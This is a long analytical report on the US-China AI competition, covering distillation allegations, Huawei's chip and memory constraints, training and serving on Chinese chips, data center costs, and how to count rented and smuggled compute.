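Distillation could also shorten the lag, because a developer that trains on a stronger model's answers gets some of the benefit of the compute behind that model. In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of extracting "capabilities worth billions" from American models since 2024. The agencies also claimed that distillation had allowed DeepSeek to understate an earlier model's training cost, which it reported as $5.6 million. China's foreign ministry called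 the accusations "groundless". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all described large distillation campaigns, but they compete with the companies they accuse.

Kimi K3's weakness in cybersecurity may be further evidence of copying. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that the results fit the allegations. One plausible reason is that the public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so a company copying their answers would learn less about that subject. But Moonshot may have put less effort into cybersecurity, or more into the subjects that popular benchmarks cover.

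Chan rejects distillation as a full explanation, arguing that it can improve a model only to a limited extent and that American researchers recognize genuine innovations by Chinese laboratories. Chan said this to a congressional committee at a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", where it was not what the audience most wanted to hear. The published methods are strong evidence that Chinese laboratories can innovate, because other developers can test them. But the methods do not show how good the laboratories' models would be without distillation.

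tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, propose separating China's homegrown capability, based on its own compute, talent and data, from capability derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other means. They consider distillation's influence plausibly significant. The distinction matters most for predictions. If Chinese models depend heavily on American ones, they would improve more slowly if American laboratories slowed down or blocked the copying. If distillation adds only a little, the lag would shrink in the first case and barely change in the second. Neither side has shown how many months distillation is worth, so the current lag is a measure of what Chinese models can do, rather than of what China could do alone.

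### Delays, unreleased models and borrowed chips

Judging by current results also misses some of the effect of a widening compute gap, because developers need time to install chips, run experiments and train a model. The models available in late 2026 owe much to the compute their developers had earlier. Freedom Frequency reports that the gap is still widening. On the formula above, doubling it would eventually add two to five months to the lag, depending on whether the compute needed falls by a factor of 60 or 6 each year.

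The best models may also be unreleased, so comparing only public models partly measures how quickly companies choose to release them. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's own version of the ECI, according to 机器之心, while its strongest released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. That gap is roughly four to six months of progress at recent rates. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a 2026 forum comment, estimated that Chinese models were less than two months behind when comparing released models, but about six months behind after allowing for Anthropic's then-unreleased Mythos. Chinese companies may have stronger internal models too.

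Even a public result can be hard to credit to one country. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen, 2026) reports that at least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. China has no chips to spare for customers abroad, so much of this computing runs on American chips. CAISI itself ran DeepSeek V4 on Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips.

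Suppose a company in Brazil uses a DeepSeek model that runs on Nvidia chips in an American-owned data center. DeepSeek's engineers deserve credit for the model's capability, but the compute is American, and the Brazilian company gets the benefit. Counting these tokens as Chinese output would greatly overstate how much AI work China can do with its own chips, but if they were counted as American output, the total would miss the customer's choice of a Chinese model.

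## Can power and volume make up for weaker chips and scarce memory?

People who measure AI capability by chips and people who measure it by electricity disagree largely about how far one input can substitute for another. If China can link enough weak chips and supply them with enough cheap power, its lack of advanced chips matters less. Huawei is the best test case because it makes most of China's AI chips and is trying several substitutions at once. According to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Huawei acknowledges that its chips are weaker and plans to make enough of them to compete with Nvidia in total computing power.

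### How many chips can Huawei make?

Epoch AI's 2026 study of Huawei's roadmap starts with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because it limits how many chips the company can finish. The researchers estimated how much HBM Huawei could get from each source in 2026 and calculated that it would be enough for about 1.5 million chips. Huawei expects to ship about that many, according to the Wall Street Journal.

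| Chip | Source of its memory | Number | Compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The last column multiplies the number of chips by the speed of each chip, which is about 0.5 H100e for both versions of the Ascend 950 and 0.76 for the older 910C. The rows add up to about 870,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's own estimate of 880,000.

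Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei would make about a quarter as many, or 1.5 million, each with roughly a seventh of the computing power, so Nvidia's total compute would be about 25 times Huawei's. Even at the ends of the confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, its total compute would be only 6 percent of Nvidia's. The estimates of smuggled memory are speculative, since the researchers inferred them from jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors, but that memory accounts for only about 230,000 of Huawei's chips.

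McGuire had reached a similar result using different production assumptions. He estimated that even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026, it would produce about 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia. Even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. McGuire wants to keep US export controls, so he has a reason to show that they work. But one of his "very aggressive" assumptions, that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, matches Epoch AI's later estimate. That was more than most outsiders had expected, though Huawei was still far behind Nvidia.

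### Linking more chips together

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks so they can work as one machine. Nvidia's comparable system connects 72 chips in a single rack. With B300 chips, the Nvidia rack has about 164 H100e of compute, while the Huawei system has about 292. Huawei gets 1.8 times the compute and about twice the memory bandwidth from five times as many chips.

The connections are slower, though. Each chip in a CloudMatrix can send the others 0.4 terabytes per second, compared with 0.9 in Nvidia's rack.

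Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects 8,192 chips. Huawei can't build a network that lets that many chips all communicate at full speed, so it arranges them in levels. A rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a group of 1,024, and eight groups form the SuperPoD. Neighboring chips have short, fast links, but data traveling between distant chips passes through shared parts of the network, which can become congested. Huawei says each chip can send about 1 terabyte per second into the network, but much less may reach a distant chip. According to Epoch AI, Huawei hasn't published measurements of how the whole system performs under load.

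This design is well suited to running "mixture of experts" models. Many large models are of this type, with hundreds of specialized parts, called experts, and each token is sent to only a few of them. Spreading the experts over many chips leaves each chip less to store and calculate. The chips exchange many messages, but the messages are tiny, so limited bandwidth between chips matters less. Training is harder because the whole cluster has to exchange updates continuously, and one slow machine can delay thousands of others.

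Larger systems also use up chips quickly. McGuire calculated that even under the aggressive assumptions, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027. Nvidia would make almost 300,000 of its racks over the same period.

### Using more electricity

Huawei's older chips need more electricity for each calculation. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists the Ascend 910C at 752 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 700 watts, which works out to about 1.1 trillion operations per joule. It lists Nvidia's B300 at 2,500 trillion operations per second and 1,200 watts, or about 2.1 trillion per joule. The 910C therefore uses about twice as much energy for the same calculation.

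Servers and networks also draw power. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that 16,000 Ascend chips in CloudMatrix systems would draw about 23 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts per chip, twice what a 910C draws on its own.

The energy penalty for serving users has shrunk. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the newer 950DT uses about as much energy per token as Nvidia's GB300, a system built around the B300, while the 910C uses three times as much. They also estimate that the GB300 generates tokens about three times as fast as the 950DT, which implies that the 950DT draws about a third of the power. For training, they estimate that the GB300 is eight to ten times as fast. If each draws as much power in training as in serving users, the same training would take two and a half to three and a half times as much energy on the 950DT.

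Better cooling can also save power. Staff at Sugon 8000, a Chinese AI cluster in Zhengzhou, told Li that liquid cooling lets almost all the electricity go into computing.

China has enough spare electricity to run inefficient chips, even if they use three times as much energy for the same work. But more electricity can't supply the memory needed to make another chip, so the elasticity of substitution between electricity and the number of chips is close to zero.

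### Larger packages

Huawei can also try to make each chip faster by putting more silicon in it. It needs a lot more silicon than Nvidia does, because its manufacturer, SMIC, can't make transistors as small as TSMC can. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million.

Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly over a wafer, the share of working dies (the yield) changes with area as follows:

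Yield of large die = (yield of small die)^(large area / small area)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimeter smartphone die with a yield of 70 percent. At the same defect rate, the yield would be only 12 percent for an 800-square-millimeter die and about 35 percent for a 400-square-millimeter die. A wafer of 400-square-millimeter dies would therefore provide almost three times as much working silicon as a wafer of 800-square-millimeter dies.

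This probably explains why Huawei's new 950 chip has only about two-thirds of the older 910C's speed in H100e. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, many of which TSMC reportedly made. The 950 depends much more on SMIC and has two dies of about 400 square millimeters each, which are easier to make.

Huawei plans to make the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, four times as fast as the 950. SMIC's next process should raise transistor density by only about 20 percent, so most of the improvement has to come from larger dies or more dies per package. China's packaging companies are experienced, which makes this plan more realistic than trying to match TSMC's transistors. But a larger package has more parts that can fail, and one failure can waste several good dies along with scarce HBM.

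Larger packages can make Huawei's chips considerably better without bringing them any closer to Nvidia's, because Nvidia is enlarging its packages too. TSMC expects its packages to grow from 5.5 times the size of the largest possible die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in 4-bit speed per chip to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027.

### Ordinary memory in place of HBM

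The two versions of the Ascend 950 have the same processor but different memory. Bandwidth is 4 terabytes per second on the 950DT and 1.6 on the 950PR. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper type of memory that CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, already makes in large quantities. Huawei describes the slower memory as a low-cost choice for the first stage of serving a model, according to *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026).

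In the first stage of answering a prompt, called prefill, the model reads the prompt, which depends mostly on calculation speed. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer, which depends more on memory bandwidth. Huawei can use 950PRs for prefill and save its HBM for the 950DTs that do the decoding. Nvidia sells a chip with specifications similar to the 950PR's, so dividing the work this way makes sense even for companies with better access to HBM.

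This substitution has increased Huawei's output more than any other. The 950PR accounts for half of Huawei's expected 2026 chips and about 43 percent of their compute, but only about 31 percent of their memory bandwidth, so it helps less with generating answers than you would expect from the H100e figure.

Huawei is also developing its own faster memory. Memory bandwidth is the number of data connections multiplied by the speed of each, so a company with slower connections can compensate by using more of them. At a conference in February 2027, Huawei will present a design with 4,096 connections, twice the standard number for HBM4, the newest generation. The conference accepts only papers with measurements from real chips, according to 李 (2026), in *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战*. The paper's acceptance is good evidence that the design works, but Huawei still has to show that it can make the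 memory cheaply and in volume.

### If Huawei had only Chinese HBM

Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026, and smuggling may not replace it. The researchers therefore estimated what Huawei could make using HBM from only two Chinese companies, CXMT and the much smaller XMC.

They started with SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT's monthly HBM production would rise from 30,000 wafers at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. They then subtracted faulty memory and the share that CXMT would sell to Huawei's competitors, and allowed five months to turn a wafer into a finished chip. For 2026, this leaves only the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM.

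Epoch AI split the resulting gap with Nvidia into two parts:

Compute gap = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM

The first part is how much more working memory Nvidia has, and the second is how much more compute it gets from each gigabyte. Replacing compute with bandwidth in the formula gives the gap in total memory bandwidth.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
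| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| **Total compute** | **About 200 times** | **About 100 times** |
| Bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| **Total memory bandwidth** | **71 times** | **32 times** |

In 2026, Huawei's main problem is a lack of memory. If it had as much usable HBM as Nvidia and still got the same compute from each gigabyte, Nvidia's compute lead would fall from about 200 times to 2.7 times. In 2028, the same change would still leave a gap of nine times. Over those two years, Chinese memory production catches up somewhat, while Nvidia moves to much faster chips. Epoch AI describes this as Huawei's constraint shifting from memory toward chip performance.

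HBM would still be the binding constraint in 2028 under the model's assumption that it limits the number of Ascend chips throughout. More HBM would still let Huawei make more chips, but those chips would do much less to close the gap. Epoch AI illustrates this with an implausibly large smuggling operation that brings in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese manufacturers supply to Huawei. The operation would cost more than $40 billion and raise Huawei's output from almost 1 million H100e to about 11 million, only 11 percent of Nvidia's.

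The ninefold figure depends on how much memory Nvidia puts in its Rubin Ultra chip. Early reports said 1 terabyte, but Nvidia has considered as little as 192 gigabytes because HBM is scarce worldwide, and Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. Less memory per chip means more compute per gigabyte. Huawei could also reduce the memory in each chip, but it would then need more processor dies for the same total memory, which could make SMIC's production the new bottleneck.

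In 2026 Huawei's chips have slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte of memory than Nvidia's, because Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will sell a version of the 950DT with less memory but the same bandwidth. Almost all of the 71-fold gap in total bandwidth therefore comes from the quantity of memory. By 2028 Nvidia leads in both memory and bandwidth per gigabyte, and the gap in total bandwidth is 32-fold.

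### Has CXMT solved the memory problem?

CXMT had already begun making small quantities of HBM3E, a recent type of HBM, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites a late October 2026 Reuters report that CXMT planned to start production within two months, although only 20 to 30 percent of its chips worked. About 70 percent of the chips made by SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, work.

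The news in December was better. Morgan Stanley's analysts found that CXMT had begun mass-producing HBM3e in November with a yield of about 40 percent, according to 快科技's *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (2026). They expect 50 to 70 percent by the second quarter of 2027. But the Japanese brokerage Nomura put the yield at only about 25 percent after final testing, according to 林's *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期* (2026). Nomura's figure may be closer to the share that chip designers can use, since they can't use memory that fails the final test. CXMT's Shanghai plant for stacking and packaging HBM has also slipped from mid-2026 to the end of the year.

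Raising the yield from 25 to 40 percent would produce 60 percent more memory from the same wafers. That would be a major improvement for CXMT but close only a small part of a 73-fold gap. Morgan Stanley expects China's HBM3E production in 2027 to be enough for about 800,000 AI chips, leaving more than 80 percent of the country's AI chips without Chinese HBM. If all 800,000 were 950DTs, they would provide about 400,000 H100e, less than 2 percent of what Nvidia will make in 2026.

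The November start also raises doubts about Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 950DTs for 2026. If a finished chip takes five months, most of this memory will arrive in 2027, so the estimate may be too high unless CXMT and XMC were already making enough older HBM. Huawei has some source of fast memory, because DeepSeek was already using 950DTs by December 1. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that Huawei ships its own HBM but doesn't name the manufacturer.

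### Training large models on Chinese chips

The best evidence that using more chips can make up for slower ones in training comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. In June 2026 it announced that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses an average of 48 billion for each token. Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens.

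Tech Buzz China and Cunningham checked whether this was possible. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so the whole run needed about 10^25:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 operations

Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800, which rules out the Ascend 910C and 950 and suggests something like the older 910B. If the chips reached 30 percent of their peak speed and lost some time to failures, the run would have taken about 1.7 million chip-days, or about 33 days with 50,000 chips.

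The claim is therefore plausible, and the estimate is consistent with Meituan's own report. The company says the run finished without returning to an earlier saved version. It has not said how long training took or how much of the chips' speed the run used, so the size of the disadvantage from using weaker chips is still unclear. LongCat also performs much worse than the leading models.

A more demanding training run would also be possible. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could train a model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about 49 days (range 33 to 146). The same number of Nvidia GB300s could theoretically do it in five days. A laboratory with 27,000 950DTs would need about 90 days, and one with 81,000 would need about 30, so in principle a laboratory can shorten the run by using more chips.

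However, the final run may use a fifth or less of the compute needed to develop a model. Most of the rest goes to experiments and further training. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think developing a model would take 50,000 to 100,000 chips for much of a year. They report that DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to save their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs, which suggests that Chinese chips remain a second choice for this work.

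Different brands of chip can't easily work together on one training run, because their software, networks and number formats differ. Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 chips in 2025. Those chips can run experiments or serve users while an all-Ascend cluster trains the main model, but a national total that includes them overstates the size of the largest possible training run.

### Serving users and improving the software

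Volume works much better for serving users. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, reportedly told investors that the company's allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips was equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham found this ratio reasonable for serving models but too generous for training:

| Task or measure | Ascend chips needed to match one Nvidia GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | About 2 |
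| Calculation speed and serving users | 3 to 5 |
| Training leading models | 8 to 10 |

They estimate that 16,000 Ascends, only about 1 percent of the number Huawei expects to make in 2026, could plausibly handle all of DeepSeek's current demand. Li's figure for the whole country is less optimistic. The Sugon cluster has 100,000 Chinese-made chips and could handle 5 to 10 percent of China's demand for tokens, so meeting all of it would take 1 to 2 million similar chips.

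DeepSeek provided stronger evidence on December 1, 2026, when it published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950DT. *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (连, 2026) quotes a company statement that the system was already handling large amounts of live traffic. The median user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received 138 tokens per second. At off-peak prices, each chip generated about 118 yuan ($18) in revenue an hour. If a 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, that revenue could cover its price in about seven weeks of continuous work, before other costs.

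The average input behind these results was about 98,000 tokens long, but the system had already processed and stored 97.2 percent of it, leaving only about 2,800 new tokens to process per request, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026). Each chip could read about 26,000 new tokens per second, or 930,000 counting the stored ones. Users with short, unrelated prompts would benefit much less from the stored text.

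AI agents typically return to the same documents and history many times, so most of the text they use comes from storage and little of it is new. This limits how far ordinary memory can replace HBM, because the 950PR's strength is processing new text. The remaining work depends more on memory capacity and bandwidth, which Huawei has less of.

DeepSeek's results contrast sharply with its earlier failure to train a model on Huawei chips. Huawei's software, CANN, arrived more than a decade after Nvidia's CUDA. Blablová and Rahman wrote in 2025 that developers found CANN unstable and poorly documented. In DeepSeek's tests, the 910C delivered 60 percent of the H100's performance, compared with 76 percent based on its specifications.

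Software can improve with use, though. Developers find faults, Huawei fixes them and learns what its next chip needs, and better chips attract more developers. Chinese laboratories have a strong reason to take part because they can't buy enough Nvidia chips, and they often publish their code. Huawei also made the 950 easier to program by adding hardware support for the way CUDA programs run, though this takes up space on a small die. Epoch AI thought this cycle of use and improvement was only beginning and that CANN was still years behind. DeepSeek's release suggests that Huawei's software is now good enough to serve at least one important model, but training demands much more of it.

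### What a dollar of data center buys

Huawei's prices make its chips look better than a comparison of one chip with another does. There is no authoritative price for the 950DT, so Epoch AI assumes $20,000, half its figure for the B300. On those prices, $1 million buys:

| Measure | 50 Ascend 950DTs | 25 Nvidia B300s | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second | 100 quadrillion | 338 quadrillion | 3.4 times |
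| 8-bit operations per second | 50 quadrillion | 113 quadrillion | 2.3 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 200 TB per second | 200 TB per second | None |

A dollar spent on chips buys the same bandwidth in both countries, but less than half as much 8-bit compute in China. Nvidia's better software probably makes its real advantage larger.

Huawei's chips have fallen behind Nvidia's on value for money. According to Blablová and Rahman, Huawei's 910B and Nvidia's H100 offered the same 16-bit speed per dollar in 2022, but by 2024 Nvidia's B200 offered about 2.2 times as much as Huawei's 910C.

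A data center also needs buildings, cooling and electricity. *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compares the cost of building a 400-megawatt data center in each country and running it for three years. Construction costs $5.5 million to $6.5 million per megawatt in China, or $2.2 billion to $2.6 billion in total, which is less than in the United States. Electricity has a negligible effect on the comparison. The paper finds that American data centers are much more cost-efficient overall, but that the two countries would be extremely close if China could freely buy Nvidia's H200. The result is very sensitive to chip prices, which companies rarely disclose.

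Cheaper construction can't make up for the difference in chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that computing equipment makes up about 80 percent of a data center's upfront cost. If a Chinese developer got everything else for free, it could spend 25 percent more on equipment than an American developer with the same budget, but it would still have only about 56 percent as much 8-bit compute. It would, however, have 25 percent more memory bandwidth, so cheap construction could give China a cost advantage in generating answers for users.

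Chinese companies can't order as many 950DTs as they want, though, so the chip's good price per unit of bandwidth is of limited use to them until Huawei gets more HBM.

### Which substitutions work?

| Substitution | Works best for | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| More chips per system | Serving large models | 3 to 5 Ascends for each GB300, all of which need memory |
| More electricity | Running older chips | Up to about three times the energy per token, which China can afford |
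| Larger packages | Making each chip faster | More silicon and more expensive failures |
| Ordinary memory | Reading new prompts | 60 percent less bandwidth than the 950DT |

Ordinary memory is the most useful of the four while HBM is scarce, because it lets Huawei finish chips it otherwise couldn't. Linking more chips and using more electricity only help it get more from the chips it already has.

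Even if all 1.5 million of Huawei's 2026 chips performed as well as the 950DT, they would match only about 450,000 to 520,000 GB300s for serving users and 150,000 to 190,000 for training. The serving figure is 8 to 9 percent of the number of chips Nvidia expects to make, and the training figure is about 3 percent. Some of Nvidia's chips are also faster than the GB300. Volume can't bring China's total compute close to America's, but it can support individual projects. For example, 50,000 chips might be enough to develop a model like Kimi K3, and that is about 3 percent of Huawei's annual output.

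## Whose compute counts as a country's own?

Chinese companies also use chips outside China. ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, has access to more than 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Norway, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). The British cloud company Nscale provides the chips, and its customer on paper is Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore. Nscale's filings for an American stock listing didn't mention ByteDance, although Spring provided 73 percent of Nscale's 2025 revenue.

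There are four ways to decide which country these chips belong to:

- **Location** is where the chips sit, which is Norway.
- **Ownership** points to Britain, if Nscale owns the chips it rents out.
- **Use** points to China, because ByteDance decides what the chips work on. The Singaporean subsidiary matters only if the analyst stops at the name on the contract.
- **Control** is the power to cut off access. Nscale has it, and so does the Norwegian government. The United States has some too, because its export rules follow American chips around the world.

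Ranking countries by the compute they host can give the opposite order from ranking them by the compute they use. Suppose one country hosts 100 units of compute but foreign companies rent 80 of them, while a second hosts 50 units, uses them all and rents another 10 abroad. The first country leads 100 to 50 in compute hosted, but the second leads 60 to 20 in compute used. Malaysia resembles the first country, since ByteDance and the American company Oracle have a very large cluster in the state of Johor. The United Arab Emirates will too if the planned Abu Dhabi campus opens and American companies use most of it.

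### The American lead under each boundary

The United States leads China whether analysts count compute by location, by the user's home country or by ownership, but the size of the lead varies a lot. *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (Konstantin Pilz and Saif Khan, IFP, December 2026) projected a lead at the end of 2026 of about 11 to 1 by location and 8.1 to 1 by the user's home country. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) puts China's projected holdings in 2026 at less than 5 percent of America's, which makes the lead by ownership more than 20 to 1.

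| Boundary | American lead over China | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | More than 20 to 1 | King |
| Location | About 11 to 1 | Pilz and Khan |
| Home country of the user | 8.1 to 1 | Pilz and Khan |
| Top five developers, by calculation speed | 10 to 1 | Pilz and Khan |
| Top five developers, by memory bandwidth | 6.2 to 1 | Pilz and Khan |

The ownership figure comes from a different study, so it may differ from the others partly because the methods differ. But counting chips by owner should give the United States a larger total than counting them by location, because American cloud companies own many chips in other countries, such as Malaysia and Ireland.

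Counting compute by who uses it instead of where it is adds the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad to China's total. If the American total stayed the same, China's would have to grow by 36 percent to lower the ratio of American to Chinese compute from 11 to 8.1. But the American total also changes, since American companies use data centers abroad and foreigners use some in the United States.

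Pilz and Khan give an 80 percent interval of 6 to 18 for the 10-to-1 ratio between top developers. All their other central estimates fall inside that range, so 8.1 to 1 shouldn't be treated as accurate to the decimal place. The differences between boundaries can still be meaningful, because many of the same uncertain chip counts go into each ratio. If China has twice as many chips as expected, its position improves in every ratio. IFP also supports tighter export controls, and a lead that shrinks when rented chips are counted is a good argument for restricting rentals.

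The fall from 10 to 6.2 comes from measuring memory bandwidth, where the H20 and Huawei's chips do relatively well, not from how compute is assigned to countries.

### What China has and what it could lose

Control is the hardest boundary to quantify. ChinaTalk's count of Chinese compute, which runs mostly to the end of 2025, allows a rough estimate because it separates chips by how Chinese companies got them.

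| How Chinese companies got the compute | H100e | Share | Could the United States take it away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% | Largely, by refusing licenses to the data centers |
| Chinese-made | 904,000 | 32% | No, though many of the chips contain foreign parts |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 16% | No, but it could block replacements |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 16% | No, but Nvidia won't service large clusters of them |

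China had about 1.8 million H100e located in the country, roughly 9 percent of Epoch AI's world total of about 20 million. Its companies were using 2.8 million, or roughly 14 percent. The count falls to 0.9 million, or roughly 5 percent, if it includes only chips China can make for itself, which is less than a third of what its companies were using.

The United States would also do badly on the strictest of these tests, because American companies depend on Taiwan for most of their new processors. But nobody in Taiwan can switch off chips already installed in the United States, so this dependence affects how fast American compute grows, not how much is running today. The same is largely true of China's imported chips, whether legal or smuggled. Rented chips are different because a customer can lose access to them overnight.

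### How much compute does China rent?

Until November 2026, renting was the easiest legal way for a Chinese company to use Nvidia's best chips. The US government banned sales of Blackwell chips to Chinese customers and reportedly limited each buyer of the older H200 to 75,000, but King notes that no such limit applied to rentals. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026). That comes to $80,000 per chip, about twice what Epoch AI assumes a B300 costs to buy, although the rent also covers the building, electricity and staff. Carnegie adds that at least eleven Chinese organizations with links to the state have sought restricted American technology through clouds in third countries.

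Individual deals like these are fairly well documented, but the total isn't. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what percentage of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say.

ChinaTalk therefore built its estimate from known projects. It gave each project a range of possible sizes, narrow where the chip count was public and wide where it wasn't. It then added a multiplier for undiscovered deals and ran a simulation that repeatedly drew values from these ranges. The median was about 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The Johor cluster is the largest source of uncertainty among the known projects. The multiplier is the weakest part of the method, since no one has data on undiscovered deals.

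King worked from the other direction and asked how much compute was available to rent at all:

1. About 20 million H100e of leading AI chips had been sold worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025.
2. Taking out sales to China and to companies that don't run clouds leaves about 16 million.
3. Taking out what the leading American laboratories use leaves about 11 million.
4. Sorting through the smaller buyers, which Epoch AI's data lumps together as "Other", leaves about 9 million.

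China could reach the upper bound of nine million only by renting every available chip on the market, leaving none for banks, universities or anyone else. King's lower bound, 670,000, is the total of the rentals that journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the real number is probably close to the lower bound, if the reports are accurate.

The upper bound is more than 13 times the lower one, but the plausible range is much narrower. ChinaTalk's median and King's lower bound are not very independent, because both rely on public reports of many of the same deals. Undisclosed contracts would make both estimates too low.

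ChinaTalk's demand-based estimate matched the total of 2.8 million H100e, but its author concedes that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out. Agreement on the total is also weak evidence about rentals. If ChinaTalk had counted 400,000 too many rented chips and 400,000 too few smuggled ones, the total would be the same.

### How much is smuggled?

The smuggling estimates start from better evidence because court cases leave records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found indictments and press investigations covering nearly 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025, which is the bottom of its range. The median of 660,000 is based on the assumption that most smuggling goes undetected, but nobody knows the actual share.

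ChinaTalk's lower figure of 452,000 adds an earlier CNAS estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 to a simulated estimate of 312,000 H100e for 2025. News of a single alleged scheme to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China had raised the 2025 estimate by 30 percent, from 240,000. ChinaTalk's range for the total, from 193,500 to 1.3 million, is probably a little too wide. It adds the low ends for the two years, then the high ends, but both years are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

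SemiAnalysis makes a much bigger claim. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), the firm said its data showed more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. The figure excludes the H20 and Nvidia's other export-compliant chips.

Converting gigawatts to H100e depends on the type of chip and how much power each one draws. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converted SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts to as many as 1.5 million chips, assuming one kilowatt each. An H100 with its share of the server draws closer to 1.3 kilowatts, which would make the total about 1.2 million H100e. If the chips were all Blackwells, which do about 50 percent more calculation per kilowatt, the total would be about 1.7 million H100e. If there were 1.5 million Blackwells, the total would be 3.4 million H100e, more than ChinaTalk's estimate for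 all Chinese compute from every source. The lower conversions are easier to believe, and they put SemiAnalysis's figure near or slightly above the top of Epoch AI's range. The claim also dates from November 2026, so it may include most of a year that Epoch AI's estimate doesn't.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) contains the public part of SemiAnalysis's evidence. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times as much as those Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records where a shipment is going, while China records where the goods were made, so a server that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and on to China appears in China's imports from Taiwan but not in Taiwan's exports to China.

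That explains how the gap can exist, but not what the shipments contain. The category includes ordinary servers, which China can buy legally. Nanos and colleagues infer from the price that many of the servers shipped contain AI chips, because those that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each. They value this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight B300s, that would be about 27,500 servers with 220,000 chips, or 500,000 H100e. This is good evidence of large-scale smuggling in 2026, but it accounts for well under half of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest depends on re-exports from the United States, which SemiAnalysis believes are the largest source, and on data it sells to subscribers.

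Rentals and smuggling can also overlap. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. US authorities suspect that some of its chips went to China. If they did, an analyst who counts Megaspeed's purchases as rented compute and its missing chips as smuggled compute would count those chips twice. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI compute, and the share is 52 percent by ChinaTalk's figures.

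### The November 2026 rule on remote access

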